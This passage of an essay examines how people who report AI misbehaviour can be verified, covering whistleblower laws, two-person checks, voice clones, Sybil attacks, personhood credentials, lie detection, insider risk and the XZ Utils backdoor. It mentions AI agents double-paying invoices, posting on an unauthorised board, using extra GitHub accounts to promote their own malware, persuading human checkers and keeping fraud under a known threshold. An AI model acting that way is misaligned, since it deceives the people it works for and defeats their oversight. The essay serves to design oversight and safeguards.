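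California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific American law on this subject. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. The EU relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
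|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
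| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |

SB 53 and the EU directive both protect employees who have reasonable grounds for a report, even if it turns out to be wrong, so an honest false alarm is less risky for them. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on it. This should help employees who would otherwise never learn whether anyone had looked into their concern.

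SB 53 has serious gaps, though. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if the risk could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An employee who noticed agents chatting on an unauthorised message board would have struggled to argue that this met the threshold. He might have had a stronger case if the company had broken its published safety rules, because the law requires large developers to follow them. This part of the law probably wouldn't cover a saleswoman who noticed the same thing.

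Embedded evaluators don't appear on SB 53's list of recipients either. Anthropic encourages its employees to tell METR about problems, but it is unclear whether this law would protect an employee who did so if the company later changed its mind. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list.

The EU's protection covers more people, and it can extend to someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. However, it protects reports about breaches of law, so an employee worried about lawful conduct may get little help. Someone working in San Francisco may also find it hard to rely on a European law against an American employer.

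The United States seems to have no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 can stop a company from suing an employee who confidentially gives the government a trade secret, but not from firing them. A group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against people who report that AI endangers public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

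### When the law requires two people

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Such a system might pick a face out of a crowd and match it to a police database. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, like the face scan that unlocks a phone.

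The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 along with other duties for high-risk systems. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom, but a delay may let a dangerous person get away.

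How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of false matches. If the second officer repeats the first one's mistake half the time because the two faces look alike, the figure rises to 5%. Requiring both officers to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and these mistakes are independent, 19% of true matches are lost.

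Under the Act's explanatory text, both people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may operate the system, and the system's own logs may be enough to record the two checks. An employer could therefore satisfy the rule with two officers who look at the same screen and report to the same manager. It would be safer if the second officer recorded a decision before seeing the first officer's, ideally with another photograph to compare.

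In *Institutionalised distrust*, Johann Laux wants institutions to assume that any overseer may fail. He borrows six principles from democratic government. Overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to a court or another body for their conduct, and work transparently. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act partly covers one of these, collective decision-making.

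Gujarat's old audit system is a useful test of such principles, even though Laux wrote about AI. It already limited how long a firm could audit the same factory and threatened to take away the licences of auditors who cheated. Auditors still falsified 29% of the readings, probably because factories chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work. Rotating auditors may help, but a new one still has the same reason to please the client.

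Groups can make bad decisions too. In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, there were groups that followed wrong AI advice. Each additional safeguard also takes time, so a hospital that needed a committee to overrule an AI's diagnosis might leave patients worse off than one that trusted a good doctor to do it.

Another objection is that every checker needs a further checker, without end. Duflo and colleagues found a practical answer in Gujarat, where engineering colleges re-checked the auditors' work. The colleges held a different class of licence, so they could never audit these factories and had no reason to compete for their business. A similar body, such as a university that takes no money from AI companies, could review an AI evaluator's work, with the right to repeat a few tests of its own choosing.

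## Tests of trustworthiness: how well an ally can be verified

The colleges that re-checked Gujarat's auditors measured the smoke themselves, so they did not have to decide whether to trust the auditors. Other people often have to decide whom to believe before they can measure anything. Suppose the building firm's site manager phones the owner to say that the AI agent is paying for timber twice. The owner has not seen any documents yet, and he will probably first consider whether he trusts the manager.

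Verifying an ally, such as a site manager, means checking whether he is who he claims to be, whether he is loyal, and whether his judgement is his own or was supplied by an AI. If he isn't loyal, he may be speaking for money, out of fear, or to help a relative sell a rival program. Tests exist for identity and loyalty, though some are very poor, but there is no test for whether his judgement is his own.

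### Identity: voices and faces

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. A magician had made the recording for $150, using a voice-cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person.

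| Pair of clips | How often the typical (median) listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They recognised 61% of the clones, but also mistook 33% of the real voices for AI. If 10 calls in 1,000 were fake, a listener this accurate would suspect about six of the fakes and 323 of the real calls, so about 2% of those suspicions would be correct.

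As *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out, deciding whether a recording is artificial is a different task from deciding whose voice it resembles. The owner might correctly judge that a voice sounds like his site manager's even though a machine is producing it.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that clones made from about four minutes of speech could sound as real as recordings of people. The researchers caution that their listeners did not know the speakers and that a clone may be less convincing to a friend or partner. This matters because many allies are friends or relatives. But the listeners heard clean recordings at home, and a bad phone line or a story about an emergency could hide a clone's flaws.

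Listening practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a study from March 2026, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech. Keeping the caller talking may help a little, since Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately.

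Faces are at least as hard to verify. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick out AI-generated faces, and those with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31%, fewer than they would have by guessing. Five minutes of training raised this to 51%, and raised the score of people with exceptional ability from 41% to 64%. The faces weren't of real people, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would spot a fake of someone they see every day. But in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with apparent colleagues, all of whom were fake, according to the police.

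### Identity: one party posing as many

An online ally may be known only by an account, so someone who reads three warnings has to ask whether they come from three people. The computer scientist John Douceur examined this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

He imagined computers that know each other only through messages. To find out whether two names belong to different machines, one computer can send each name a puzzle at the same time, hard enough to keep an ordinary machine busy for a minute. If both answers come back within the minute, the names must have at least two machines' worth of computing power behind them.

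However, the test must be easy enough for honest people with old computers to pass, so a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If the puzzles don't all go out at the same moment, one machine can solve them in turn and pose as any number of participants.

Vouching does not keep out fake identities. If the group admits any newcomer whom q members vouch for, someone who already controls q members' names can add as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and timing.

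This undermines any method that counts supporters. The rule that 3f+1 generals can tolerate f traitors doesn't help if one traitor can enrol as several generals. An AI agent also has a large ρ when the task is writing messages. The weakest honest participant might be a volunteer with a free hour, and in that hour an agent could write comments under a hundred names. The agent that used two GitHub accounts to back its own malware could presumably have used ten with little extra effort.

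A person's body is harder to copy than an account. In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people gather at the same time and each gets one token. This meets Douceur's requirement that the test be simultaneous, because nobody can be in two places at once. A family or small firm can get the same assurance by meeting in one room.

### Credentials for real people

Larger groups can't all meet, so some researchers want to create the trusted authority that Douceur's result calls for. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe an issuer, such as a government office, that checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two websites can't tell that they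 share a user.

With such a system, an agent that wanted ten accounts on one site would need the help of ten people. The system could also let employees warn the public anonymously, and readers could still tell that 30 warnings came from 30 people.

Most objections concern the issuer of the credentials. To stop people from applying twice, it has to recognise them, which may mean keeping passport details or eye scans. Regulators in Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity, to stop collecting data. A government that ran the scheme could refuse credentials to its critics or issue them to people who don't exist. Many people also have no identity documents, including some who most need to be heard.

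It seems reasonable to require a credential where a site counts votes or reviews, but not for reporting a danger. An employee who fears her employer may not trust a mathematical guarantee that nobody can trace her, so she might stay silent.

A credential also proves very little about its holder, who can sell it, lend it or let an AI write with it. Nobody doubted that the site manager was one real man, but he could still have taken a bonus for keeping quiet or believed the agent's explanation.

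### Loyalty: lie detection

People are poor at telling from someone's manner whether that person is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which 24,483 people judged statements without equipment or training. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, since they tended to believe what they heard.

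Most of these lies were trivial ones told by strangers, and the judges had nothing to check them against. In everyday life, people catch liars by other means. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had found out from other people or from physical evidence, and fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The study depended on the students' memories and left out lies they never discovered, but it suggests that the owner would learn more by calling the timber merchant than by watching the site manager's face.

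The polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning, detects lies better than unaided judgement, but not well enough to screen people. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That accuracy is generous, since the typical score in the studies it reviewed was slightly lower, and those studies asked about specific incidents, which is easier than asking whether someone has ever betrayed a secret.

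The examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to fail few innocent people. The percentages in the table are calculated from the Council's counts.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

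If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and 80% of spies and 16% of innocent employees fail the test, then 8 spies and 1,598 innocent employees fail. About 199 of every 200 people who fail have therefore done nothing wrong. The stricter standard of proof in the last column doesn't fix the test, because it misses eight of the ten spies. An employer also learns almost nothing when someone passes under that standard, since the chance that any employee was a spy was only 0.1% to begin with.

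The result depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose something has already gone wrong, and one of ten people must be responsible. At the more sensitive setting, the culprit fails 80% of the time, and on average 1.4 of the nine innocent people also fail. About 36% of failed tests then belong to the culprit, compared with 0.5% in the screening example. That is still far too low to convict anyone, but it shows why starting from specific evidence is better than testing everyone's loyalty.

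Even a perfect lie detector would miss an ally whom an AI has persuaded, because it detects only differences between what people say and what they believe.

### Loyalty: vetting and monitoring

Employers who handle secrets rarely rely on a single test. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by using access the organisation gave them to behave in potentially harmful ways. Their *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by RUSI, divides the defences into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, such as background checks, and measures taken afterwards, such as continued monitoring. Both kinds depend on good management.

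Continued monitoring matters because people change. A background check may uncover old debts or a false degree, but it can't reveal a bribe that somebody will offer next year. It is unclear how well either method works. Martin and Mercer say many practices in this field have little basis in evidence, and that practitioners struggle to identify valid warning signs. Since the most capable insiders may never be detected, nobody can count how many the checks have missed.

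Monitoring can also deter honest allies. Someone who knows that her employer reads her messages may be less willing to tell an outside evaluator that an AI system is misbehaving. If she does report it, the employer's security team could easily treat her as an insider threat. Any organisation that monitors its staff needs a channel for such reports that its managers can't read.

Part of the attack on XZ Utils was building a record of good work, which most people would probably accept as proof of loyalty. XZ Utils is a small file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021 and many more over the next two years. The program's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer who had written openly about his mental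 health. Other accounts, which hardly anyone has heard from since, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control.

In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a hidden back door. It could have let anyone with the right key run commands on many servers. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a project in which he had no role, and published his findings on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the project's new release. Others could confirm his findings by examining the same files.

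To prevent the XZ Utils back door, vetting would have had to expose Jia Tan as a false identity despite more than two years of useful work. A credential limiting each person to one account might have removed some of the complaints that pressured the maintainer to share control, but a real person could have done everything Jia Tan did. Andres Freund found the back door without having to judge Jia Tan's character. But he was partly lucky, because the attackers' code was slow enough to notice, so the case is poor evidence that outsiders will find the next back door.

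On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room where executives met. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

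The complaint alleges that the employee had no authority to enter the room and that cameras recorded him near it on several days. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the complaint also alleges that someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build and hide a recorder, that he looked behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag. But L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that no footage shows anyone installing the recorder and that OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card.

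In November a judge released him on bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later they said one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and his computer contained trade-secret material. His lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

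If the allegations are true, a man with two good degrees and five years at Meta got through OpenAI's hiring process and betrayed his colleagues about a year later. If they are false, he has lost his job and spent several weeks in jail because of a false alarm. In both cases the investigation began with an object found in a room and only then turned to particular people. The charge has nothing to do with a misbehaving AI system, but an AI company that asks its staff to act as allies has to consider both betrayal and false accusation.

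### Judgement: beliefs that an AI supplied

Suppose the caller is the site manager and is completely honest. He says he has looked into the timber payments and they are fine. The agent may have persuaded him of this, and no test would show it.

To find out whether an AI caused the site manager's belief, the owner would have to know what the manager would have believed without it. Researchers can estimate this for groups, as Cheng and colleagues did in the quarrel experiment, but the result is an average that doesn't show which participants would have felt just as sure of themselves anyway. The owner also can't compare the manager with an identical person who had no contact with the agent.

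A false belief that someone has argued an ally into can feel to him exactly like a true one he worked out himself. He may even be able to give reasons for it, since a persuasive AI will have supplied them. Most people who wrote with a slanted assistant did not notice its effect, and Asch's students denied that their partner had helped them hold out against the majority. If the owner asks an ally whether the agent has influenced him, he will say no whether or not it has.

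A note of what the site manager thought before he spoke to the agent would help a little. If he wrote "three deliveries, five payments" and now thinks there is no problem, the owner knows that something changed his mind and can ask what it was. He may have had a good reason, such as learning of two deliveries that nobody had told him about.

The owner can still work out how much the report is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is misbehaving, and an unaffected ally misses misbehaviour 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Suppose also that the agent has talked the ally round with probability s, in which case he says that all is well whatever the truth. A report that all is well is then

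((1 − s) × 0.30 + s) / ((1 − s) × 0.95 + s)

times as likely if the agent is misbehaving as if it isn't. The closer this ratio is to 1, the less the report tells the owner.

| Chance that the agent has persuaded the ally | Chance of misbehaviour after "all is well" | Chance of misbehaviour after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 10% | no alarm occurs |

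The last column does not change, because in this example a persuaded ally never raises an alarm, so any alarm comes from an ally who has kept his own judgement. An owner who suspects that the agent has been talking to his staff should therefore trust their reassurances less, but has no reason to discount their warnings.

That is only true if the AI wants people to relax. It could also persuade someone to accuse a rival product, or convince a user that his sister is dangerous, and then the reports to suspect would be the ones that raise an alarm. The figures in the table are invented, since nobody has measured s for the colleagues or relatives of people who use AI systems.

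### Safeguards that rely less on character

Nobody can verify an ally completely, so it makes sense to limit how much depends on them. The table lists six ways to do this and the kinds of compromise each one addresses.

| Safeguard | Helps against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can reproduce | All five kinds, for the claim it supports | Whatever the ally leaves out, and records that the AI has altered |
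| Contact by a separate channel | Impersonation | Every compromise of the real person |
| A phrase agreed in advance | Impersonation | The same, and anyone who has learned the phrase |
| A checker chosen at random | Bribes or pressure arranged beforehand, and volunteers with an interest | A cause that affects everyone in the pool |
| Criteria written beforehand | Persuasion and pressure during the check, and self-interest | Impersonation, and misbehaviour that nobody foresaw |
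| A reviewer who has not used the AI | Persuasion by the AI, and dependence on it | Bribes, impersonation, and AI-written material in the file |

Reproducible evidence is the most widely applicable test because it makes the ally's character largely irrelevant. If the site manager sends delivery notes and the owner compares them with a statement straight from the bank, it matters little who sent the notes or why. Freund's discovery and the student's sandbox test on GitHub both worked this way. Both are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how often the method works. The Gujarat trial is better evidence, although it tested re-checks together with changes to the auditors' pay and selection.

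An ally's silence is harder to check than an ally's report. An ally who has taken a bribe will withhold evidence such as delivery notes, so someone else must be able to get it. Confidants are also hard to verify because they often have no evidence that others can reproduce. A sister, for example, can show that her brother has missed work for two weeks, but not that a chatbot is the reason.

The owner could use a separate channel by hanging up and ringing the site manager on a number he already had. An impostor would then need to control the phone as well as the email account. If the chance of controlling each is 10% and the two chances are independent, the chance of controlling both is 1%. With an AI agent, the two chances may well be related, because the bookkeeper might have given the same agent access to her email, calendar and contacts. Calling a number that the agent could have edited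 would not count as using a separate channel. No trial seems to have measured how much calling back helps against AI impersonators, but it takes a minute, and the Arup employee might have discovered the fraud by doing it.

In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word for this purpose. The evidence that such checks work is also anecdotal. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive got a call from someone convincingly imitating the chief executive's voice. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. With a question about something recent, nobody has to remember a phrase for years. Both methods fail if the AI can read messages that contain the answer or the secret word. Two people can also agree on a second phrase that means "I can't speak freely", which reveals that an ally is under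 pressure, as long as the ally is willing to use it.

Random selection works because nobody can bribe a checker in advance without knowing who it will be. If one of ten possible checkers is friendly to the company, a company that chooses its own checker can pick that person every time, while a random draw picks them only 10% of the time. The Gujarat trial is again the best evidence, with the same limitation. The draw has to happen shortly before the check, or there will be time to approach the person chosen. Random selection adds nothing if all ten checkers work for the same manager or read the same AI-written summary, and it adds very little in a family with two people to choose from.

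The evidence for writing criteria beforehand comes from other fields. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found that people choosing between a man and a woman for police chief adjusted what counted as merit to favour the man. This stopped when they had to commit to criteria before learning the candidates' sex. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 of 25 trials did. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

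In the building firm, the owner could write in January that he will suspend the agent's payments if they exceed the value of signed deliveries by more than £500. If the agent offers a fluent explanation in March, the site manager only has to compare two numbers, not decide whether the explanation is convincing. The rule will miss a double payment of £490, and an agent that has read it could keep every discrepancy below the limit. It also won't catch anything the owner didn't anticipate. So the criteria should say what triggers a check, and people should stay free to raise other concerns.

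A reviewer who has not used the AI has not been exposed to its explanations. In a small study by Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006), five fingerprint examiners each saw a pair of prints that they had judged to match years before, but were told that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called them a match. If misleading context can sway experts in this way, it seems wise to withhold the AI's explanations from the reviewer until the reviewer has recorded a view. The study did not involve AI, but the finding by Berger and colleagues in favour of independent judgements also supports this approach.

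Reviewers who never use any AI system are becoming hard to find. It is more practical to require that they haven't discussed the matter under review with the agent involved, or with another model that might share its errors. Reviewers who have never worked with the agent may also raise more false alarms, because they could mistake its normal behaviour for a fault.

Several of these tests take little effort to combine. The owner could draw a name each quarter and give that person the bank statement, the delivery notes and the rule from January before they see anything the agent has written. An impostor, a bribed colleague or a persuaded one would find this harder to get past than a question about whether the accounts are in order.

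### Who verifies the verifier

Every safeguard still needs somebody to carry it out. The owner could check the site manager, an accountant could check the owner, and someone would then have to check the accountant. The same problem applies to the issuer of a personhood credential, since Douceur showed only that a trusted authority is necessary, not where to find one.

In practice, the chain of checks can stop when another check would cost more than it saves. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of being unreliable, and relying on an unreliable one would cost the firm £50,000, so the expected loss is £5,000. Each check costs £300 and catches 80% of what the earlier ones missed. The first check saves £4,000, the second £800 and the third only £160, so the firm should stop after two. If the second checker relies on the same AI-written summary as the first, the second check saves nothing, and the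 money would be better spent on checking a different source.

Computer science has a more exact version of the problem. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into code a machine can run, could put a back door into other programs and into every new copy of itself. Nobody would find the back door by reading the source code. People could inspect the compiler with another tool, but they would then need to verify that tool too.

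David Wheeler later worked out a test. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from elsewhere, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. Under the right conditions, the two should be identical. The second compiler only has to be free of the same back door, even if it isn't trustworthy in general.

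The same is true of people. The owner needs someone whose reasons for being wrong differ from the site manager's, even if that person isn't beyond suspicion. The timber merchant had been paid twice and would have to return half the money. His confirmation of the double payment was strong evidence because he had this reason to deny it.
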